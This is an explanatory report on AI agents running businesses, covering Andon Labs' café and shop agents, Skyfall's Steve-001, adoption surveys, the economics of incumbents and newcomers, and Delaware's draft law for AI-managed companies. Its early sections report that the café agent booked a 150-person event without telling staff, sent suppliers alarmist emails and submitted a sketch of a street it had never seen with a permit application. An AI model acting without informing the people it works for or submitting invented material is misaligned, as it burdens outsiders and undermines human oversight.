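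Andon Labs later replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model behind Mona. A barista interviewed in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) found the earlier Mona relaxed and open to suggestions, while the new one checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the interview, the shop had no buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday when nobody could let the driver in.

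A sudden change of routines like this one makes it harder for market selection to work. It also makes the café's accounts harder to interpret, since the profit or loss reflects the decisions of two different managers.

Early reports on the café's finances differed sharply in tone. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in mid-May. The same month, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café was struggling to make a profit, with more than $5,700 in sales but less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Neither figure showed how well the café was trading, because much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs and the sales figure left out the cost of making those sales.

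By early June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of 300,000, a loss of almost 94%. The café was still open in November and still unprofitable, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money or paid some of the bills itself.

The number of customers is more informative than the balance. After two weeks, *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026) estimated 50 to 80 customers a day. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one purchase can cover several people and some early visitors may have bought nothing. But the drop is large enough to suggest that many of the first customers came to see the AI and did not return.

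Tuutti also found that on many days Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue. This is mostly evidence of how little the café sells, not of how expensive AI is, and a cheaper manager would not bring in more customers. If each purchase brings in $8, ten purchases bring in $80, which would not cover a day's pay for a barista or a human manager.

Mona's mistakes also took up other people's time. When it ordered the wrong thing, it often sent suppliers several emails with "EMERGENCY" in the subject line. Mona's first application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

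This is an economic problem as well as an ethical one. The café's accounts leave out the wholesaler's time, but a wholesaler who had to deal with a thousand Monas would probably charge for cancelled orders or refuse to do business with them. AI-run firms would then have higher costs than the first experiments suggest. If a person had to check every outgoing message instead, the firm would have to pay that person.

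### Three online businesses with an AI in charge

Online businesses avoid many of these difficulties. They have no fresh food to store or shop to open, and the ones Skyfall bought already had customers. Skyfall's original plan, described in July in Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026), was to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double its revenue within six months. AI would handle pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people gradually withdrew.

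By November 2026, Skyfall had bought three businesses and launched Steve-001, the network of AI agents that runs them. Steve uses a model of each business, written in code, that relates customers, product use, revenue and costs. Before spending on an advertising campaign, for example, Steve can estimate how many visitors would come and how many would buy. Afterwards, it compares the forecast with the result and adjusts the model. This addresses the poor planning that Skyfall saw in its amusement park game.

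A human owner still sets the direction. A separate program checks each proposed action against the owner's rules before Steve can carry it out. According to Skyfall AI's announcement, the check has four possible results: Steve acts, acts and notifies the owner, waits for approval, or does not act. An owner might let it give refunds of up to $30, for example, and decide on larger ones herself. How much control she hands over therefore depends on the limits she sets. If she let Steve spend $10,000 without asking, it would run a business with $5,000 of monthly revenue almost entirely by itself. With a limit of $30, she might still make most of the important decisions.

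The system's best-documented mistake happened during a routine website update. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a growth agent assigned the job of publishing the update to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back. The two kept passing the job back and forth. Neither accepted responsibility, and one of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Passing on a job an agent can't do is sensible once, but neither agent had a rule for what to do when the same job came back.

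Steve eventually changed its own rules so that when two agents disagree about who should do a task, a coordinating agent decides. This stops the loop only if the coordinator assigns the task to an agent that has the necessary access, or gets that access for an agent that lacks it.

The commenter on Byrnes's post expected AI managers to avoid much of the waste in a human hierarchy. The two agents had no careers to protect, but they still wasted time as two departments might, and the solution was to give them a boss. Some of the overhead in a management hierarchy comes from dividing up the work, so replacing people with software does not remove it.

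The financial results are mixed. After Skyfall had run two businesses on Steve for a little over two months, one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, and the other's was about 3% below its level at purchase. Steve had been running the third business for only a week.

More than doubling revenue would be impressive for any new manager, but the growth may not all be due to Steve. Skyfall measured it over a quarter, which may have begun before Steve took over. The percentage also doesn't show the size of the business, since growth from $1,000 to $2,277 a month would produce the same figure. Nor does higher revenue always mean higher profit. If Steve had spent an extra $5,000 on advertising to bring in $3,000 of sales, revenue would have risen and profit would have fallen.

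Skyfall AI describes the second business as having "stabilized" after five years of declining revenue. Its revenue is down 3%, which could mean that it has stabilized or that it is still declining. If revenue had been shrinking by 17% a year, a drop of about 3% in two months would simply continue the trend. The business has at least started to attract new customers, after a period with no new paying users. Another six months should show whether the decline has stopped.

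### No comparison groups

Many new cafés lose money. About a third of new American workplaces close within two years, and almost all of those are run by humans. To judge Mona, we would need to know how a first-time human owner would have done with the same premises, budget and baristas. Few would have ordered the eggs that Mona did, but many would also have lost money.

The same problem affects the successes. Suppose that one in ten small online businesses doubles its revenue in a given quarter for reasons unrelated to who manages it, such as a mention by a popular website. If a company bought two such businesses, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would double its revenue that quarter. Skyfall deserves credit for publishing its weak result alongside the strong one. But other companies may have tried the same thing without reporting it, since founders have little reason to publicize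 an AI's losses.

Andon Labs has published many of its agents' mistakes, which makes its accounts more believable than an advertisement, but embarrassing mistakes also attract attention. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) is too harsh in finding no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the company behind it. The founders told Leib that they wanted to learn how AI managers fail before such managers become common, and they have learned a good deal. But the company now also has a product to sell, since in September it announced Pion, an agent that other people can use to run their own organisations.

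Publicity also affects the results. Luna's shop, Andon Market, got national newspaper coverage in its first month, which is free advertising that an ordinary gift shop or the thousandth AI-run shop would not get. Even so, SFGate's reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Its weak sales are therefore more worrying than an unknown new shop's would be.

Other features of the experiments make AI look worse than it might be in normal use. Andon Labs gave Luna an expensive lease and let it choose almost everything else, whereas a chain that wanted to save on managers would start with a tested product range and existing suppliers. Luna and Mona ran on models well behind the current best. Andon Labs was also in no hurry to stop the losses, because it learned from them. A commercial owner would have changed the stock, fixed the memory problems or closed the shop much sooner.

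Human help is harder to account for. A barista who corrects the orders and an engineer who reminds the agent of its policies are both doing part of the manager's job. Ten hours of such help a week at $40 an hour would cost about $20,800 a year, which would double the cost of the AI manager in the wholesaler example. Some of this work would only have to be done once. If an engineer spends a month teaching Luna to keep a list of its rules, every copy of Luna can use the list. But each new café would still need baristas to correct its orders.

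None of these businesses has yet shown that an AI can run an ordinary shop at a profit. This is evidence against the claim that AI agents were already competent shop managers in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about agents built on newer models, and weaker still about simple businesses such as vending machines, where most of the published failures are from 2025.

### How to run a fair test

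A fair test would compare profit after all costs in AI-run firms and in similar firms run by people. For each firm, it would calculate

$$\text{profit} = \text{sales} - \text{goods} - \text{rent} - \text{wages} - \text{AI costs} - (\text{hours of human help} \times \text{hourly pay})$$

and report set-up costs separately, spread over the years that the equipment should last. The hours of help would include the owner's time spent on approvals and the engineers' time spent on repairs. If someone lent the firm free premises or free computing, the accounts would charge it the normal price.

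The researchers should randomly assign firms to AI or human managers. If owners chose, the most desperate might be the first to try AI, and their firms would do badly under any manager. A third group, with human managers who use the same AI as an adviser, would show whether the AI is better in charge or as an assistant. The researchers should publish the plan in advance and include every firm that closes in the results, because an average of only the surviving firms would leave out the worst outcomes.

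How many firms the test needs depends on how much profits vary and how small a difference it has to detect. With the usual statistical standards, the number in each group is about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly profit among similar firms and δ is the difference that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. If profits vary by $40,000, detecting a $40,000 advantage takes about 16 firms in each group. Detecting a $10,000 advantage takes about 256. A saving as large as the $100,000 a year in the wholesaler example would show up in a very small trial, but most of the effects that matter for slow market selection would not.

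The test should last at least two years. By then, curious visitors would have stopped coming, and the managers would have faced a few rare problems, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a dispute with the landlord. A change of model during the test would be realistic, but the researchers would have to record it and report the results from before and after the change separately.

Vending machines would be the cheapest place to start testing AI management. An operator with 500 machines could randomly assign half to AI and leave the rest to their usual managers, with the same products and the same people refilling them. Petersson told *Fortune* that AI is zero years away from replacing the people who run a vending business, a forecast this experiment could already check. He estimated two years for something like Walmart and about five for health care.

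## Adoption data: whether incumbents or newcomers gain

An established firm can respond to a low-cost AI-run rival simply by renting the same AI. If that works, competent AI managers need not displace any existing firm, and a newcomer's advantage might last only a few months.

### Why established firms might keep their customers

The management scholar Jay Barney argued in 1991 that a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. An AI manager that anyone can rent for $20,000 a year meets only the first condition. Suppose an AI-run wholesaler of bicycle parts opens and undercuts an established one. If the founder of the old firm replaces her $120,000 manager with the same AI, the two firms have the same management costs, and competition passes the saving on to the bike shops. The newcomer still has to find customers, which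 the old firm already has.

Another management scholar, David Teece, concluded in 1986 that when rivals can copy an innovation, the firm with the complementary assets often profits from it. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which sold the first CT scanners in the early 1970s. Hospitals that bought scanners also needed training and servicing, and General Electric already had the staff to provide them. EMI lost its lead within about six years and soon left the business, even though it had started with a much bigger technical advantage than a firm would get from renting an AI manager.

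In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs write about AI far more capable than a competent manager, but their points about competition apply here too. They think large firms may have better access to computing and closer relationships with AI developers. When every firm has the same AI, a firm's own data may set it apart. That would favor the old wholesaler, which has ten years of orders to learn from, over a newcomer with none.

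They also warn that if only a few companies supply the AI, those companies can raise prices for everyone who depends on it. With a surplus of $200,000, the bicycle wholesaler is better off with an AI manager at any price below $100,000. A lone supplier could therefore take most of the saving, and neither incumbents nor newcomers would gain much.

AI might also remove some of the limits on how large a firm can grow. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits come largely from human nature. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and many work less hard when nobody is watching. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. A company can also use the data its agents produce to improve all of them at once, which favours the company with the most data. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational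 costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. In that economy, the wholesaler would lose its customers to a giant retailer that had added bicycle parts to its range, not to an AI-run start-up.

The economist Tyler Cowen predicted nearly the opposite in a 2023 opinion piece republished by Advisor Perspectives. He expected AI to shrink big companies, and pointed out that the image generator Midjourney had 11 full-time employees and OpenAI about 375, while Meta had more than 60,000. OpenAI has since grown to thousands of employees, so it was small partly because it was young. The two predictions are still compatible, because Cowen measures a company's size by its employees and Hadfield and Koh by the number of markets it operates in. A company with 50 people and 100,000 AI agents could operate in a great many markets.

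### Why they might respond too slowly

Even if any firm can rent an AI manager, an established firm may have less reason to do so than a newcomer. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because part of the new profit only replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a wholesaler earns $100,000 a year from bike shops. It could open an AI-run discount website that would earn $120,000 a year but take all of those customers. The wholesaler would gain only $20,000 a year, while a newcomer opening the same site would gain the full $120,000. If setting up the site costs the equivalent of $50,000 a year, only the newcomer would profit from doing it.

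Once the founder expects a newcomer to open the site anyway, she should open it first, because she would lose her $100,000 either way. The replacement effect therefore delays firms mainly while they feel safe from newcomers.

An owner who manages her own firm has a more personal reason to wait. If the wholesaler's surplus is $200,000, she takes home $140,000 when she manages it herself and $100,000 when an AI does, so she gains from switching to the AI only if she could earn more than $40,000 doing something else. An owner who employs a manager for $120,000 would gain $80,000 by switching.

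Reorganising is also expensive. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of processes, where changing one often means changing those that depend on it. A start-up can design its processes around AI from the beginning. Census data on American factories in 2017 and 2021 support this. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first. Those that got through the dip later grew faster, but young firms generally coped better than old ones.

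Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) is the best-known account of how a worse product can win. In one of its examples, small steel mills that melted scrap began with reinforcing bars, the cheapest and least profitable kind of steel. Large steelmakers were glad to give up that business. The small mills then improved and took over one better product after another. An AI-run wholesaler might similarly start with one-person repair shops, whose $40 orders cost an established wholesaler more to handle than they earn, and bid for larger customers as its AI improves. The comparison is weakened, however, because an established wholesaler can also try an AI agent on its smallest accounts next month, whereas a large steelmaker could not rent a scrap mill for $20,000 a year.

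Christensen's theory also fully fits only a few of his own examples. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked 79 experts about 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. The experts judged whether incumbents had been steadily improving their products, whether those improvements exceeded what customers needed, whether the incumbents could have responded but did not, and whether they suffered as a result. Only seven cases (9%) met all four conditions. The experts were judging with hindsight, and a newcomer can win even when some conditions aren't met, but the theory is still a poor reason to expect that cheap, mediocre entrants will usually win.

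The objection that incumbents will adopt the same AI is a good reason to doubt that AI-run newcomers will destroy existing firms, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will come to manage firms. If the founder responds to her new rival by letting an AI run the wholesaler, the firm survives and keeps its name and customers, but an AI still manages it.

### Which firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they measure different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey of businesses with employees, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026) gives a more recent result from the same survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and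 Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

| Source | Date | Sample | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to early 2026 | About 117,000 US employers | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
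| Kent Applied | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | US employers, same survey | The same | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | Any current use | 69% |
| Benaich, on Ramp | September 2026 | US businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Benaich, on McKinsey | May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

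The Census survey is the most useful source for comparing incumbents with newcomers, because it counts small firms in proportion to their numbers. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and companies that use Ramp have already chosen a fairly modern way to pay their bills. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but this appears to be the Ramp figure, which covers only Ramp's customers. A weakness of the Census survey is that only about 10% of the firms it contacted replied.

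AI use is highest in the largest firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six Census surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Age matters in the other direction. Yotzov and colleagues found less AI use at older firms and at firms with older directors. An earlier Census paper, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, also found more use among young firms in data from 2023 and 2024. But when it weighted firms by number of employees, use was high among the youngest and oldest firms and lowest in between, presumably because many of the oldest firms are very large.

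The laggards are therefore mostly small, established firms, like the twelve-person bicycle wholesaler. Almost four in five firms of its size reported no AI use. Wholesale is also one of the slower sectors to adopt AI, along with retail and manufacturing, while information, finance and professional services lead. In wholesaling, an AI-run newcomer would face few competitors already using AI, while in finance it would face many. But in the earlier Census paper, the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. Some may have been right, in which case an AI-run newcomer would have had no advantage over them.

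According to Kent Applied, the share of American employers using AI grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, half of them would be using AI by late 2029, far sooner than AI-run newcomers could take half of a market, even with the 30-point growth advantage considered earlier.

Firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the beginning of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that the actual share at the end of June was in line with this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20% to 23% of firms surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI six months later. The result for October was slightly above that range.

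Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and about 30% said yes by February 2026. Willison notes that the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

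### How much firms hand over

A firm counts as an AI user in these surveys whether an agent sets all its prices or an employee asks a chatbot to improve an email. The more detailed questions in the Census survey help separate these cases. Among firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for information technology. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common uses.

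That order is surprising if AI is taking over management from the bottom up. Buying stock is routine and gives quick feedback, so an agent ought to take it over before strategy. The likely explanation is that firms were asking AI for advice about strategy, which needs only a chatbot subscription, whereas automated purchasing has to work with the firm's stock records and suppliers.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also gives enough detail to estimate an upper limit on how many employers had handed over much of anything. About 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks, so at most 34% had replaced any tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The share of all firms that had replaced more than a few tasks was therefore at most

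$$0.18 \times 0.34 \times 0.29 \approx 1.8\%$$

Firms run by AI would be a small part of that 1.8%. The estimate misses firms that used AI from the start, since they had no human tasks to replace, and the survey excludes firms without employees. But among ordinary employers, AI management was very rare less than a year ago. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

Firms that used AI in more parts of the business tended to do better commercially and were more likely to have cut staff. This doesn't show that AI caused either result, because successful firms can afford more software. But the pattern suggests that if management passes to AI through adoption, well-run firms may hand it over first.

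Executives have handed over little of their own work. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed mostly chief executives and finance chiefs. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours, or about 3% of a 45-hour week. Roughly nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

They also expected AI to have modest effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% on average and cutting employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. The expected job cuts were larger at big firms and in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail. Replacing the bicycle wholesaler's manager with AI would save about 5% of its revenue, so few of these executives can have been planning a change like that.

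Executives know their own firms, but they may be as overconfident about their work as the game designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They also answered before most of 2026's models existed. The most important measure here is how often a board or an owner lets AI make a decision without a person approving it, and none of the survey results cover that.

### A boom in one-person firms

If AI is helping newcomers, the effect should show up in the number of new businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* counts 501,609 business applications in October 2026. These are only requests for a tax number, and the Bureau expects just 27,867 of them, or 5.6%, to lead to a business with a payroll within a year.

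In *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, Duprey (2026) calculates that monthly applications since January 2025 have averaged about 70% more than in 2018 and 2019. Duprey thinks AI is the most likely reason, because it can now draft the website, advertisements and accounts that a founder once had to pay several people to produce. Low consumer confidence may also have led people with jobs to start a second source of income.

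Growth in business applications is mainly in firms that do not plan to hire. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed about the same. Nearly half of the increase came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance. According to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities found that applications had risen 24% since the launch of ChatGPT, to 5.6 million in 2025, with the strongest growth in the sectors most exposed to AI.

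However, the shift towards one-person firms began long before ChatGPT. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) shows that firms without employees have been a growing share of American businesses since 1997.

Few founders credit AI with their decision to start a business. Terrazas (2026), in *2026 New Business Formation*, surveyed 1,051 new owners for the payroll company Gusto. In 2025, 60% used AI to help launch their business, twice the share of two years earlier, but only 3% said they probably would not have started without it. If that 3% held for all applicants, AI would explain about 15% of the 24% rise in applications since ChatGPT's release. But people are bad at judging what they would have done otherwise, and a payroll company's survey may include few of the one-person firms where the growth has been.

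*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of all firms registered in China up to the end of 2024, makes a more careful attempt to isolate the effect of AI. It compares small areas that already had many people with AI skills with those that had few, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The areas with more AI skills saw a sharp rise in new firms, equal to 6% of all firms founded nationally. All of the rise came from small firms, many of them started by first-time founders, while the number of new large firms fell. But China also ended most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, and areas with many AI specialists might have recovered differently from the others.

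Even if AI caused much of the boom, these are mostly very small businesses that people still run themselves, using AI. They also take in little money. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Demographic Characteristics of Nonemployer Business Owners* (2025), American firms without employees had $1.7 trillion in receipts in 2022. That is about $57,000 each, less than half the salary of the wholesaler's manager.

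Some of the new firms will grow. The Richmond Fed (2026) expects the rise in applications since early 2025 to produce real businesses, because applications have historically moved closely with the number of new workplaces. But that pattern comes from a time when more founders planned to hire. The application figures also don't show, so far, that new firms are taking customers from old ones. If they aren't, that would fit the earlier evidence that most growth comes from incumbents.

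### Buying firms to put AI in charge

An investor who buys a firm avoids both the newcomer's lack of customers and the old owner's reluctance to change. The bicycle wholesaler with a hired manager makes $20,000 a year. If small firms sell for four times their yearly profit, an investor can buy it for $80,000. Replacing the hired manager with the $20,000 AI manager raises the yearly profit to $100,000, so she recovers the purchase price in less than a year.

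This opportunity won't last if other investors have the same idea. Ten of them with the same AI would bid the price up to nearly $400,000, four times what the wholesaler could earn under AI. The seller would then get most of the gain. Barney made the general point about strategy in 1986 that a firm earns no unusual profit from buying something whose price already reflects what it will be worth. The investors who profit will be those who buy early, bargain well or run the AI better than others.

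The winning bidder also risks earning almost nothing on her $400,000 purchase if AI-run newcomers later drive the wholesaler's surplus down to $88,900. Buying therefore makes most sense in businesses where loyal customers or scarce licences make it hard for newcomers to enter. But if bike shops are loyal to the wholesaler because they like its founder, some may leave when she does.

Buyers can also acquire firms whose owners overrate their own management and would never look for an AI manager. These owners may still accept a good offer, especially if they want to retire and have nobody to take over.

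Some investors are already buying firms to introduce AI into them. In 2025, the American venture capital company General Catalyst set aside about $1.5 billion to build AI companies that buy established service businesses, such as call centres and IT support firms. Such plans mostly aim to automate employees' work under human managers, so they are only a first step towards AI-run firms. Skyfall goes further by letting AI make most daily decisions, but it has bought only three businesses, with mixed results. Official business surveys do not count firms bought for this purpose, so nobody knows how common such purchases are.

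### Where each route looks most likely

Entry looks most likely where customers compare prices, opening costs little and the firm needs few staff. Online shops that sell standard goods fit this description, as do simple apps and routine digital services. Restaurants and cafés open and close often, but Mona's results suggest that AI is not yet good enough at running them.

In banking, insurance, large-scale manufacturing and chain retail, AI is most likely to move into management through adoption by established firms. These firms have brands, data and distribution that a newcomer would take years to build, and the largest firms already use AI the most. They would probably keep people at the top, because a mediocre chief executive would cost them so much.

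Buying existing businesses suits trades with many small firms, regular customers and a lot of office work, such as accounting, IT support and property management. Customers in these trades seldom switch for a slightly lower price, which protects badly run firms from newcomers but makes them attractive to buyers.

Any of these outcomes is possible for the bicycle wholesaler. An AI-run website could take its brake-cable sales, but an investor who wanted as customers the bike shops that rely on it for advice and quick deliveries would do better to offer to buy the business when its founder is ready to retire.

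## Company law: whether an AI may manage a firm

An investor who buys the bicycle-parts wholesaler can let an AI manage it without asking anyone's permission, but she may have to appoint people to oversee the AI. If the wholesaler is a Delaware corporation, section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law requires a board of directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other body that the law treats as a person. Delaware's rules have effects well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

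Under the same section, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Directors can therefore let someone else set prices, order stock and choose staff, and nothing in the section prevents them from using software for this. So a corporation can already be run by AI, as long as it has a human board.

Other countries have similar rules. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director who is a natural person, so other companies can fill the remaining seats. German law requires every managing director of a GmbH, the usual form for a small company, to be a natural person with full legal capacity. These rules don't let an AI be a director, but they don't require the human directors to come up with the decisions themselves.

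Directors remain responsible for what they approve. British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, and one who signs whatever an AI proposes is probably breaking it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. But the statute describes the experts as persons, so a director who relied on an AI could not be sure of the same protection.

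### Companies without a board or an owner

The wholesaler could avoid having a board by becoming a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, agree on how to run it in a contract called an operating agreement. In the mid-2010s, the law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out that this contract could put software in control. The founder would form an LLC, write into the agreement that the company must do whatever the AI decides, transfer the warehouse to the company, and then resign as its only member. The AI would not need to be a legal person, because the company already is one. The company would then have no human owner, which is the fifth degree of handover.

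Bayern's last step is the doubtful one, because many LLC statutes, including Delaware's, normally dissolve a company that has been without members for about 90 days. One suggested workaround is for two such companies to own each other, though a court might well reject it. The founder could still get most of the same result by remaining a member and never interfering.

Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments would find it hard to close such gaps because they compete to register companies. A company can register in one place and do business in another, where courts usually apply the law of the place of registration to the company's internal affairs. If 49 American states banned companies controlled by software, the fiftieth could still register them and collect all the fees. LoPucki expected these companies to do best in crime because algorithms can't be imprisoned.

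There are signs of this competition. Landymore (2026), in *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for companies run entirely by AI agents. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of an AI company warn that AI-run businesses will move offshore if the United States doesn't offer them a home (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But Delaware's offer comes with conditions that an ordinary LLC doesn't face, which a simple race to the laxest rules wouldn't produce.

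### Delaware's draft law

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create a new kind of business called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. It would allow AICs only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules.

Each AIC has one member. The draft's company provisions allow that member to be an individual, but its sandbox provisions admit only organisations registered in Delaware, so the wholesaler's founder would have to set up another company to own her AIC. In her application, she would explain what she wants to test, what could go wrong, how she would end the test and which rules she wants waived. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would normally decide within 30 days.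 The agency in charge of a rule could veto its waiver, and criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply.

The member appoints an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention", so a firm whose owner approves every order might not qualify. The agent could do almost anything a human manager does, including deciding to pay profits to the member, for any lawful purpose except banking. The draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the company's name, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its principal drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits too.

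People keep considerable power over an AIC. The member can retrain or replace the agent, read all the company's records and close the company. If the agent stops working, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. An AIC without a member has to dissolve, so it cannot be Bayern's ownerless company and could reach the fourth degree of handover but not the fifth.

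The Secretary of State would set a minimum level of capital for AICs. If the minimum were $50,000 and the wholesaler had debts of $110,000, it would need assets of more than $160,000, including at least $50,000 in cash or short-term securities. In return, the member would not be liable for what the AI does. The member would lose this protection if the company had too little capital at the time, if the member used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if the member let it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

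Read literally, the draft may remove much of that protection. The member must keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its debts by the minimum, and a creditor can enforce this duty. If the AI lost an $800,000 lawsuit, the member might have to contribute most of the $800,000. Another clause makes the company's debts solely its own, so a court would have to reconcile the two clauses. The founder behind the member would probably still be protected, because she owns it through an ordinary company with its own liability shield.

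The agent has to document every action in a signed record. If each price change counts as an action, an agent that resets 4,000 prices a night would produce almost 1.5 million records a year. Software can easily produce that many, but nobody would read most of them. The draft also makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance, because it presumes that the company knows any fact its AI holds or can work out, and that the AI intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

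Before doing business, an AIC has to disclose who is behind it, that it has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain. It may test its service only on organisations. The wholesaler could sell brake cables to an incorporated bike shop but not to a cyclist. Andon Labs' shop and café sell to the public, so they could not take part as they are now.

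The Secretary of State, or someone she appoints, could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved. The grounds include harm to the state's interests, a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything. The member could appeal to the committee but not to a court. Every applicant also has to swear that it can shut its agent down.

Under the draft law, a test could last 24 months and the sandbox 30, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment. Two years is long enough for a fair comparison between AI-run and human-run firms, but the draft doesn't require one. Records that companies submit would be exempt from public-records requests. The committee would have to publish a final report but could leave out confidential details, so outsiders might never learn how often the AI managers failed.

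### Who wants the law, and who objects

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) traces the project to a joint resolution of the state legislature and a working group under the Secretary of State. The people designing the test would gain if it succeeded, though that doesn't make the draft bad. Zeberkiewicz is a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm that could expect work from a new type of company. Norm Ai, which John Nay runs, leads the public-private partnership developing the rules for businesses that take part. The state also has an interest, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit".

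Their main argument is about accountability. AI agents already make transactions, and when one causes harm, the victim may not be able to find out who is responsible. A registered company with a name, an address and some money gives the victim someone to sue. *How to Count AIs*, a paper from March 2026, makes a similar case for "A-corps", which AIs would run and humans would own. Without them, it argues, agents that can split into many copies are hard to tell apart or connect to an owner.

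On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, objected in a letter to Delaware's governor that the plan could let owners and investors escape liability for harm. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he asked for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, also complained about a lack of transparency. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield too generous.

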